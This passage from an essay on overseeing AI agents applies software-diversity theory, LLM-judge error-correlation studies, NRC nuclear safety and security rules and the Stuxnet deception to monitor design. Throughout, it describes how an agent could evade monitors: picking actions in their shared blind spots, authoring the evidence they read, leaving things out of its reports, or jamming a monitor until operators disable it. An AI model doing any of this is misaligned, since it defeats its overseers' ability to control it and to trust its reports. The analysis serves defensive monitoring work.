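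The argument also applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model that Hughes published in 1987 for plant hardware. An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, either of which is enough. If one fails to start, the operating conditions are probably harsh or the maintenance poor, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, both pumps fail in the same 10% of conditions and work in the rest. The second pump then adds no protection, even if nothing connects it to the first.

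### Deliberately different methods

People who write the versions separately but in much the same way will tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. Call them a(x) and b(x). The probability that a program from each method fails on the same input is

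E[ab] = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose type A monitors miss half the actions in one hard tenth of all bad actions, and type B monitors miss half the actions in another. If the two tenths don't overlap, a type A and a type B monitor never miss the same action. If they overlap as much as expected by chance, they share 1% of all bad actions, and the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, as independence predicts. If they are the same tenth, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%.

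An agent that knows where the overlap is can partly avoid this improvement. If it takes only actions in the overlap, both monitors will miss 25% of them, whether the overlap is 10% of all bad actions or 1%. A smaller overlap still helps, because it is harder to find and may not contain anything that serves the agent's purpose. But a joint miss rate measured on random actions would fall tenfold, which overstates the improvement against this agent.

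Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The 27 programs showed a positive correlation. An experiment with planted errors showed a negative one, but they call that case rather contrived, and it needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. Regulators may give credit for diversity, but an engineer with only two programs can't estimate how much the difficulty functions overlap.

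Different methods are still the better choice if they are otherwise equally good, but often they aren't. Suppose a weak type C monitor misses 60% of bad actions, regardless of their kind, and fails independently of a type A monitor that misses 5%. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, while two separately built type A monitors miss 2.5%, so an operator who chose the first pair for its independence would let more bad actions through. A second copy of the same type A model would help less than a separately built one, because it will tend to miss whatever the first copy does.

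### Correlated errors in language models

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models than in hand-written programs, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

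When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%, because every Helm question has three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. After allowing for other features, models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

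Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The results suggest that models share misconceptions, but they don't give the joint miss rate, which is how often two monitors miss the same bad action. An operator needs that rate too, because two monitors that can only approve or block always agree when both miss a bad action.

Accuracy complicates the comparison. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for this by measuring

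(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers. On this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from other models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A monitor that resembles its agent could have the same bias. If the agent switches off a log on the mistaken assumption that another program records the same logins, a similar monitor may make the same mistake and approve the change without any collusion.

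The models in both studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested newer ones as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two judges that each err 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. Multiplying that by 7.7 gives about 4.9%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time.

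Hossain and colleagues also calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlate, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that two judges always err together. On RewardBench the averages were:

| Pair of judges | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| One frontier model and one small open-weight model | 0.07 |

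Using judges from different providers hardly made them more independent, but using judges of different capability levels did. Hossain and colleagues convert correlations into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ their average correlation. Six frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. Adding five small open-weight judges raised this to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Like the type C monitor, the small judges are more independent but less competent.

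It isn't clear why the frontier judges share so many errors. The correlation among them barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, based on which pairs the small judges found hard. Perhaps frontier models find different pairs hard than small models do, or perhaps they learned from similar data. Mistakes in the benchmark may also contribute. If 3% of its reference answers were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to err on the same 3%.

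The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference answers in another dataset, choosing pairs where the change would make a group of judges with a shared bias wrong. The majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The average may therefore be low even when a few monitors fail together, and those few may decide the vote.

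Even a very different kind of model may share many of a language model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With another such classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

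Some of these may not be real errors. Most of the judges gave lower ratings on average than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that nobody had written down. If so, the problem is in the instructions, and replacing the judges wouldn't fix it. Monitors could have the same problem if the operator's definition of a bad action is incomplete.

### Shared errors without collusion

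These language-model results come from exam questions and ratings of written answers. Monitors that read an agent's actions may share more or fewer errors. But unless all bad actions are equally hard to recognise, honest monitors will tend to miss the same ones. An operator should therefore record joint misses separately for each kind of action. In the example where a tenth of bad actions are hard to recognise, two monitors jointly miss only 2.5% of all bad actions but 25% of the hard ones.

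This also affects what counts as the agent's reach. An agent can make two monitors fail together without editing a log or a test suite if it can find an action that both will misjudge. Keeping the monitors on separate machines doesn't prevent this.

Two monitors approving the same bad action is only weak evidence of collusion, because both can fail on the same hard case. The 27 programs had no aims and no knowledge of each other, yet they failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The language models in these studies answered questions and graded answers. They had no agent's bad action to cover up, so their shared errors don't show that they would knowingly approve one. A low correlation between their errors wouldn't rule that out either, because a monitor could report honestly on every test case and still choose to approve certain bad actions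 elsewhere.

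## How US nuclear regulation divides defects from attacks

When reactor designers began replacing analogue protection equipment with software, they ran into the problem of mistakes shared by redundant channels. If four channels run the same program, one bug could stop all four on the same unusual input, and an attacker who knew about the bug could supply that input. The NRC deals with the bug under its safety rules and the attacker under its security rules, which are based on different ideas of independence. Two systems are independent for safety purposes if the same defect is unlikely to disable both, while their independence for security purposes depends on whether one adversary could disable both. Monitors need both kinds of independence, because an agent that looks for their shared blind spots is an attacker trying to exploit a defect.

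### Common-cause failure as a design defect

NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), better known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, explains how NRC reviewers should judge an applicant's defences against common-cause failure in digital equipment. A footnote limits the term to failures caused by latent design defects, which are hardware or software mistakes that nobody found during development and testing. If bad fuel oil stopped two diesel generators, or an intruder switched them both off, the failure would fall outside this definition.

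The NRC puts these failures "beyond" the design basis, meaning it judged them possible but too unlikely to consider fully in the design. Applicants may therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions about the plant instead of the pessimistic ones they use for ordinary accidents. The NRC treats single random failures more strictly because some will probably happen during the plant's life. Ranking failures by likelihood makes sense for bugs, but it makes less sense when an agent can seek out a blind spot.

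The assessment begins with how much each system matters. A reactor trip system needs a thorough analysis. The chiller that cools the control room needs less, because the operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down. But if a minor system is connected to a more important one, the applicant has to assess it as strictly as the important one. By that rule, a small program that shortens long files before a monitor reads them needs as much scrutiny as the monitor.

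The applicant then treats the plant's systems as successive layers of defence and looks for defects that could defeat several layers at once. These are most likely in redundant parts that have the same requirements, run copies of the same software or depend on each other in ways nobody noticed. A defect may keep equipment from acting, or make it act when it shouldn't. Partial action can be worse than none because operators may take longer to notice the failure, for example if half of the emergency cooling starts while the display shows that all of it has. A monitor that reads half the changed files and reports a complete review would be misleading in the same way.

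### Eliminating, mitigating or accepting a failure

An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure by building diversity into the system. Under the NRC guidance, each diverse part must be able to do the whole safety job alone. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communication link whose failure could prevent the job from being done. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Two monitors from rival companies would not meet this condition if both depended on the file-shortening program.

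Testing can also rule out a failure, but only for very simple devices. The applicant has to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program and every change of operating mode. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations (2²⁰), and testing them all at 1,000 a second takes under 18 minutes. Testing every pair of successive combinations at the same rate takes about 35 years. A monitor that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could receive 10⁴⁰⁰ different texts, so no operator can rule out its blind spots by testing every input.

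For less important systems, the NRC accepts a looser argument that failure is unlikely enough, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. Much of the evidence for an AI monitor is of this kind, such as careful training and months of use without trouble. The NRC wouldn't accept that evidence as sufficient to dismiss common-cause failure in a reactor trip system.

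If the applicant can't rule out a failure, another system can make up for it. The backup may do the same job or a different one, and it doesn't have to meet the full safety standard if it is reliable enough. It can be a person with a switch if there is enough time to act. The switch should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, because a command can't get through frozen software. An operator's stop button for an AI agent should also connect downstream of whatever might fail.

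The remaining option is to accept the failure, after showing that the plant could withstand it. If the failure coincides with one of the more common disturbances, the radiation release must stay within 10% of the dose guideline and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline, and both the cooling circuit and the containment must stay intact. An AI operator could accept a failure of every monitor if the agent worked on a copy of a database and could not publish its changes, because the worst result would be a ruined copy.

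### Six kinds of diversity

NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 method for finding shared weaknesses in reactor protection systems, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The NRC still lists it as useful guidance. Each kind has a rough counterpart for monitors:

| Kind | Example in a plant | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | analogue and digital trip circuits | a language model and a fixed list of forbidden actions |
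| Equipment | hardware from two manufacturers | servers from two suppliers |
| Functional | control rods and injected boron, which both stop the chain reaction | a monitor that blocks payments and a bank limit on their size |
| Human | separate design teams | separate teams writing the monitors' instructions |
| Signal | pressure and temperature readings | edited code and network traffic |
| Software | separately written programs | separately trained models |

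Signal diversity helps most against input shaping, because the agent has to make two different records misleading. Functional diversity may help most when the monitors share blind spots, since a bank's limit still applies even if every monitor approves the payment. Software and human diversity probably add less than they seem to, because separately written programs and separately trained models often fail on the same cases.

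Nobody has a reliable way to add the six kinds of diversity together. A later report, NUREG/CR-7007, gives a method for scoring a system's total diversity, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant shouldn't rely on the score alone. Even a system with a high score would have little protection against an agent that had the administrator password for every monitor.

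### Risk arguments since 2023

Until recently, a 1993 policy required applicants to provide a diverse backup if a common-cause failure in their digital system could disable an important safety function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the agency's commissioners to let applicants use risk-based arguments instead, even if this meant having no diverse automatic backup.

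The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with changes set out in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. An applicant must now show that each common-cause failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it adds too little risk to matter. If the risk is significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse backup.

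Control rooms need displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it. Dorman had advised against allowing risk arguments on this requirement, because without such controls a common-cause failure would leave the operators unable to run the critical safety functions by hand. In the final policy, the commissioners went further than the staff and let applicants propose an alternative if the plant is comparably safe.

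Dorman wrote that experience was too limited to estimate with confidence how often digital common-cause failures happen. The staff therefore accept risk calculations that use a deliberately high value for this frequency. For the most important systems, they won't approve a numerical argument that a better design has made such failures less likely.

Suppose that an accident which needs the digital trip system happens once in 2,000 years, and that a separate backup fails one time in 1,000. If the applicant assumes that the trip software always fails, the reactor goes unprotected with a frequency of

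1/2,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000,000 per year

Under NRC guidance, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small, so it might be acceptable even though nobody knows how reliable the software is.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected that the guidance pushes applicants towards assuming that the failure is certain or nearly certain, which could skew the results. NRC staff disagreed in their *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* and repeated that they lack the experience to quantify the probability. In answer to another comment, they wrote that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of common-cause failure.

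The same approach would suit an AI operator who can't run the tens of thousands of tests needed to measure how often several monitors miss the same bad action, when such misses are rare. The operator can assume that all the monitors built on similar models miss the action, then ask what else would stop it. The operator would still need separate evidence that those remaining safeguards work.

### What the digital safety guide covers

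Regulatory Guide 1.152 covers programmable digital devices in safety systems. The NRC's fourth revision, issued in July 2023, replaced the guide's own advice on a "secure development and operational environment" with criteria from IEEE standard 7-4.3.2-2016. The 2011 edition defined a secure development environment as one that keeps unwanted and undocumented functions out of the product. It defined a secure operational environment as one that protects the installed system from misbehaving connected equipment and from people who gain access by accident. These definitions are narrower than the protection against attackers that the name suggests.

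The NRC draft of the 2023 revision describes these criteria as protection against non-malicious acts. The plant must assess where its safety equipment is vulnerable to such acts, and must receive, store and test the equipment in a secure place before installing it. The cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers malicious cyberattacks, and Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to comply.

Regulatory Guide 1.152 is meant to address mistakes such as a technician connecting a laptop to the wrong channel and overwriting the pressure at which it trips. If the technician overwrites that number on purpose, the cyber rule applies instead, even though the channel is in the same state.

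Safety reviewers also don't judge whether a security feature would stop an attack. Under the draft, they check only that it doesn't make the safety system less reliable, and the NRC would rather keep such features out of safety systems altogether. That is reasonable, since a virus scanner that freezes a trip processor can do the same harm as an attack. But someone else has to check that the scanner catches viruses, and that the safety case doesn't rely on it to stop an attack it would miss. An AI company could have the same problem if one team measured a monitor's accuracy while another controlled the passwords, and neither asked what the agent could do with a password and a blind spot in the monitor.

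### The design basis threat

The security rules are based on a design basis threat, defined in 10 CFR 73.1, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. These attackers are well trained, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to attack. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with weapons and explosives. The threat also includes vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.

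The rule says that someone at the plant may help the outside attackers, either passively, by giving them information, or actively, by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining in the violence. It also lists an internal threat separately. IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* counts vendors, contractors and suppliers among the possible insiders, including people with remote access. Although it is not a person, an AI agent with a company account would fit that description fairly well.

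The published rule omits details such as the number of attackers, and the NRC has kept some cyber requirements out of the public regulations because they are sensitive. A plant's owner doesn't have to design against an attack by an enemy state. Below that limit, the owner can't dismiss an attack by arguing that it is unlikely, although an applicant may do so for a software defect that adds little risk.

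An AI operator could describe an agent in the same way, by listing its tools and passwords, what it knows about its monitors and how many attempts it gets. The operator would need to revise the list whenever a more capable model replaced the old one. A plant has a similar problem when attackers acquire new methods, but its insiders don't usually become more capable every few months.

The cyber rule, 73.54, requires high assurance that a plant's computers and networks can withstand cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. It covers the systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm them. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC revised in February 2023, describes nested security levels, with the most important equipment in the innermost levels and data flowing only outwards from them.

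### Target sets

A target set is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious core damage. If attackers leave out any one item, the core avoids serious damage. Spent fuel has its own target sets. The physical security rule, 73.55, requires each plant to identify its target sets and to consider cyberattacks when doing so. The rule's current form comes from a 2009 revision, and existing plants had to comply with the NRC changes by 31 March 2010.

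Take a simplified reactor with two cooling pumps, each with its own power supply. Both pumps draw from one water tank, and either is enough to cool the core. The target sets are:

- the tank
- both pumps
- both power supplies
- pump 1 and power supply 2
- pump 2 and power supply 1

An attacker who gets into a room containing pump 1 and power supply 2 can stop all cooling. An engineer looking for shared design defects could easily overlook this pair, because a pump and a power supply have little design in common. According to NRC guidance on common-cause failure, the systems involved are usually identical. A fire analysis would find the pair, since both items are in one room, but it wouldn't find two items in different rooms if the same stolen key opened both rooms.

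The NRC tests plants with exercises in which a mock attacking force tries to get to a complete target set and simulate its destruction. What the force can get to depends on its skills, the fences and guards, and how much time it has. Its reach is all the sets of equipment it can disable before the guards stop it. A plant is secure against that force if no set within the force's reach contains a complete target set. The rule already defines protection by reach, though it doesn't use that word. It doesn't matter whether the items in a target set are similar, share a cause of failure or have ever failed together.

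The owner can also use the target sets to decide what to defend. The guards only have to save at least one item from every target set. In the example, saving the tank, pump 1 and power supply 1 is enough, but saving the tank and both pumps is not, because the attackers could still destroy both power supplies.

Monitoring systems have target sets too. Suppose three monitors check a coding agent's changes, and a release program holds back any change that at least one of them objects to. The two target sets are the release program alone and all three monitors together. The operator therefore has to keep the release program and at least one monitor, along with its evidence, out of the agent's reach. If the release program holds back a change only when at least two monitors object, any two monitors form a target set, so at least two have to stay out of reach.

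The comparison is weaker for a monitor's judgement. Restricting physical access can protect a pump's ability to work, but a monitor on a secured server may still approve a bad action that is hard for it to detect.

### An attacker who triggers a defect

The safety and security rules may together cover everything, since the safety analysis limits the damage from a defect and the cyber programme keeps out anyone who might exploit it. Existing provisions partly support this view. The cyber rule covers digital safety systems, and the target sets take cyberattacks into account. The NRC guidance on common-cause failure also includes controls on access to equipment that someone could tamper with among the features that add to defence in depth.

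But that guidance doesn't cover the possibility that someone chooses when a defect causes a failure. It lists events, unexpected external stresses and plant conditions as possible triggers. When applicants analyse equipment that starts up wrongly because of a defect, they treat the false start as the initiating event and don't have to assume another accident at the same time. That is reasonable for bugs, since the two would rarely coincide, but an attacker might make them happen together.

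The risk calculation has the same weakness. The figure of one in 2,000,000 assumes that the trip software fails, but it also assumes that the accident and the backup's failure happen by chance. If an attacker could start the accident, trigger the software defect and disable the backup at the same time, the frequency would depend on how often somebody tried.

The owner of a reactor can accept this if the cyber programme keeps attackers away from the software's inputs. Even then, an attacker may be able to find the defect outside the plant. The IAEA guidance warns that nuclear plants use technology common in other industries, and that attacks on it there could affect a nuclear plant too.

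An AI operator can't keep the agent away from the monitor's inputs. An agent that submits an action its monitors can't recognise as bad triggers a latent defect through the normal input, without any unauthorised access. Analysts using the NRC's safety model would look for the blind spot but treat the action as a rare coincidence. A cyber programme would allow for the agent acting deliberately, but most of its defences would be against break-ins, which the agent doesn't need.

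### The 2026 draft guidance for new reactors

The NRC's newest cyber guidance brings the two kinds of analysis closer together. It accompanies Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology. Part 53 has its own cyber rule, 73.110. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft from June, would extend the guidance to plants that are licensed under the older rules but choose to follow 73.110. The draft isn't yet a final NRC position.

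The analysis has up to three stages, and the owner can stop once it is clear that a cyberattack can't cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. In the first stage, the owner assumes that attackers can make the plant's digital functions misbehave and checks whether the design alone keeps the radiation dose within limits. The owner has to look for accidents that the safety analysis left out, including any that only a cyberattack could cause. These could include cases where an attacker triggers a common-cause failure during an accident, although the draft's wording is more general.

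The second stage covers whether attackers could get access to the equipment, and any attacker who does is assumed to succeed at once. Countermeasures at this stage have to work without action by staff or a digital system. A ban on wireless connections qualifies, and so does hardware that passes data in only one direction. Detection and response are considered at the third stage, when the owner works through detailed attack sequences, including simultaneous attacks on several systems.

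The NRC draft also describes common-cause access, a counterpart to common-cause failure in which an attacker who gets past one boundary can then attack many critical systems. It recommends limiting how many of these systems share a security zone. An owner can take credit for a backup means of emergency response only if it is independent and not vulnerable to the same cyberattack. Even an analogue backup may have a digital weakness. In the draft's example, someone tampers with a digital calibration tool before delivery, and the tool then sets an analogue system wrongly. The same tool may reach both the main system and its backup, even if their designs are very different.

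An attack that only causes a safe shutdown generally doesn't count as harm. The draft uses a definition from Regulatory Guide 5.71, under which a compromised support system has no adverse impact if it only makes a safety system act correctly or fail safe. The equivalent for an AI agent would be jamming its own monitor and having its actions blocked as a result. One such incident is harmless, but if the agent did this every day, the operator might switch the monitor off.

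The first stage is easy to apply to an agent by asking what it could do if every monitor approved everything. The second is harder because the assumption that access means success, taken literally, would rule out every monitor that reads the agent's code. A workable version would assume that the agent has compromised everything it can write to or configure, such as logs, tests and the monitor's settings. Separate tests would be needed to measure how well the monitor judges the code itself, using bad actions chosen by someone trying to get them approved.

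## Stuxnet and the falsified sensor readings

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and hid the sabotage from the plant's operators. Zetter (2025), in *Fully Operational*, told a US congressional subcommittee that it probably reached the plant in late 2007. Nobody discovered it until 2010. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported from interviews with unnamed officials that the United States and Israel had built it.

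The Iranian operators had control-room displays, an automatic protection system and a way to inspect the programs in their controllers. The attackers could falsify the data that all three relied on.

### A 21-second recording

A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. They were an old design that often broke, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the protection system Iran built to cope with the breakdowns. When a centrifuge vibrated too much, the system closed the valves around it so the rest could keep running. If the gas pressure then rose too far, it opened an exhaust valve. One controller, an industrial computer, handled up to six cascades and also supplied the readings for the control room.

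The first version of Stuxnet took over this controller. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, found that the malware waited about 30 days for the plant to run steadily, then recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds. During the attack, which could last a little over two hours, it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't leave, and it replayed the 21 seconds of readings in a loop. According to the technical analyses, the malware spent most of the month waiting, although Zetter describes a month of recorded readings.

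The displays and software alarms therefore showed normal pressure. The protection program kept running, and the attackers didn't have to change its logic, which the attackers in the later TRISIS case set out to do. The program received the same replayed readings, so nothing triggered it, and any command it gave never reached the valves. The replay at Natanz replaced all the readings at once, whereas the accidental fault in a shared sensor in the reactor example left the other channels with true readings.

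A second version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges through a different set of controllers. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, it recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner disagrees, arguing that the malware suspended the normal program, so the controller's memory still held the speeds from before the attack and any display would have shown those. An operator would have seen a normal speed in both cases.

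Langner also found that the second version left the pressure protection system working. Symantec's researchers thought this version halted the speed controller code that would probably have shut the machines down safely. Both may be right, since they were describing different controllers.

### Three checks within one attacker's reach

Engineers could check a suspect controller by connecting a computer to it and reading its program. But the malware was on that computer as well, and Symantec found that it removed the malicious code from whatever the engineers asked to see. Zetter adds that if they loaded a fresh program, the malware inserted its code into that one too.

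For the pressure attack, the three checks compare as follows:

| Check | Source of its evidence | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Displays and alarms | the controller | replayed old readings |
| Automatic protection | the controller | supplied the same old readings and cut off its commands |
| Program inspection | the engineers' computer | hid the malicious code |

The displays and the automatic protection relied on the same source of evidence. Program inspection used a second source, and it would have been a fairly independent check against random faults, because a broken controller wouldn't make another computer display a clean program. But it added nothing against these attackers, who had compromised both the controller and the computer used to inspect its program.

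Counting the devices would have been just as misleading. Each cascade had 21 smaller pressure controllers, 15 of which operated the exhaust valves. Langner thinks the malware recalibrated them through the main controller so that they treated any pressure as normal. Natanz probably also had a redundant version of the main controller, which could keep the plant running if one unit failed. The attack code included routines for that version.

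Some arithmetic shows how much the source of the evidence matters. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong, so the odds that all is well are 9 to 1. A check gives a normal result 95% of the time when all is well and 10% of the time when something is wrong. One normal result therefore multiplies the odds by 9.5. If three checks all give normal results, the odds that all is well become:

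- 9 × 9.5³, or about 7,700 to 1, if each check has its own independent evidence
- 9 × 9.5, or about 86 to 1, if all three repeat one source
- 9 × 0.95, or about 8.6 to 1, if they repeat one source and the possible trouble is an attacker who always makes it look normal

In the last case, the operator has three reassuring results and slightly less reason for confidence than before looking.

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that exploited the same weakness. The malware was designed to introduce small errors into high-precision engineering and physics calculations, though SentinelLABS hasn't established which calculations were the target. Repeating a calculation on a clean computer would have revealed the error, so the malware spread to other computers on the same network, where it could produce the same wrong answer. Matching results from five infected computers would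 therefore not have been independent evidence that the answer was right.

### Evidence the attackers couldn't change

A clean computer might have been the cheapest independent check at Natanz. According to Symantec, the code that hid the malicious program was entirely on the engineers' computer, so a clean computer should have revealed what the controller was running. When Langner's team studied the second version in a laboratory in 2010, they noticed suspicious data traffic within hours. But someone at Natanz would have needed a reason to look and a computer that had never opened an infected file.

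Staff might also have heard the second attack. In one phase it slowed the centrifuges for 50 minutes and was meant to bring them almost to a standstill. Langner thinks experienced staff would have noticed if they had taken off their ear protection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, were less sure that the machines slowed so much. The speed may have fallen by less than a fifth before the attack ended, which would have been harder to hear.

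Sanger reports that the Iranians eventually came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This wouldn't have done much against the pressure attack, because nobody can see the pressure inside a pipe. The pressure controllers had their own readouts, but if the attackers had changed the calibration, those were probably wrong too. A separate gauge with its own display and no connection to the controllers would have shown the true pressure. Natanz had far more instruments than the European plant its design came from, but the pressure sensors Langner describes sent their readings to equipment that the attackers could reach.

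The attackers couldn't hide broken centrifuges either. CBS News reported that IAEA inspectors had cameras at the plant's exits and could count the broken machines as workers took them out. The camera cases were built to reveal tampering, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz*. Albright and colleagues concluded from the inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. At that rate, a plant with about 8,700 centrifuges would lose at most about 220 in three months, so the losses were probably well above normal.

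### Why the broken centrifuges didn't reveal the cause

Counting broken centrifuges doesn't show what broke them, and operators at Natanz were used to breakages. Their displays marked each isolated centrifuge with a grey dot, and these dots were so common that they appeared in official press photographs. The attackers kept the damage small enough to look like a quality problem, expecting the Iranians to blame bad parts or incompetence. An official told Sanger that Iran had fired people.

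The protection system had the same limitation during the speed attacks. If it was still working, as Langner believes, it would have isolated each centrifuge that broke. The operators would then have had accurate information from a channel that this version of the malware did not tamper with, but each isolation would have looked like another routine failure.

Other figures made the plant look healthier than it was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* gives an average output of 117 kg of enriched uranium compound a month between late November 2009 and late January 2010, up from 86 kg previously, when one more cascade was enriching. A manager who watched only the output would have seen it rise by more than a third around the time of the heavy losses.

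The Iranians' precautions also made the count harder to interpret. When a few centrifuges failed, they would sometimes shut down all 164 in the group to look for sabotage. Images from the inspectors' cameras showed that the Iranians had removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well, so the number removed probably overstated the number broken. The inspectors had installed the cameras to make sure nobody moved nuclear material without permission, not to diagnose mechanical failures.

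The explanation finally came from outside the plant. Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* recounts that a Belarusian security company found Stuxnet's files in 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing. Somebody had submitted a sample of the first version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but researchers didn't recognise it until they had studied the later versions.

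Even then, the link to the broken centrifuges was uncertain, though the attackers' intent was much clearer from the code. In December 2010 Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but considered faulty manufacturing possible. McDonald and colleagues couldn't determine whether the pressure attack had succeeded, and Langner notes that no outsider knew how many controllers the malware had infected.

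### An agent's account of its own work

A monitor that reads only an agent's report, like the one in the login-page example, is in a similar position to the operators at Natanz. If the company adds a second monitor to read the test results the agent saved and a third to read the notes it kept while working, the agent has still written all the evidence. A list of edited lines from the system that stores the code would be a second source. But if the agent can configure the tool that fetches the list, the monitor is like an engineer inspecting the controller's program on an infected computer.

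The deception at Natanz took far more work than a misleading report would. The attackers had registered a server for the operation by November 2005, two years before the first known sample appeared. They tested the malware on replicas of the Iranian centrifuges, and Langner estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. An AI agent needs none of that preparation, because reporting on its own work is already part of its job and it may only have to leave out a sentence to mislead.

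An agent's misleading account of its own actions is weaker evidence of bad aims than a replayed recording is. Sensors don't loop the same 21 seconds of plausible readings by accident, but every summary leaves something out, and an honest agent may omit the wrong thing or misunderstand what it did. The operator should give the monitor better evidence either way, because an honest mistake can hide a dangerous change as well as a lie can.

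Stuxnet also depended on the plant staying the same. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade, which Langner says would have made the pressure attack useless. Rearranging an agent's monitors would probably give less protection, because the agent might be able to work out how they had changed and write a different account.

Some kinds of independent evidence are easier to get for software than for centrifuges. An operator can keep a copy of every line the agent edits and rerun its tests on a machine it has never used, whereas the Iranians couldn't rerun the last two hours of a centrifuge's operation. But a bad change to software may not leave physical evidence like a broken centrifuge. If the log of administrator logins is missing, nobody may notice until there is a break-in they can't trace.

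Even when bad changes cause visible problems, an operator who expects some problems may not notice a few more. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a month and 5% of them normally cause trouble. Sabotage that raises the rate to 6% would add two bad changes to the usual ten, but chance alone often moves the monthly total by three. If problems occur independently, the expected excess would not reach two standard deviations until the agent had made about 1,900 changes, which would take more than nine months.

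## TRISIS and the reprogrammable safety controller

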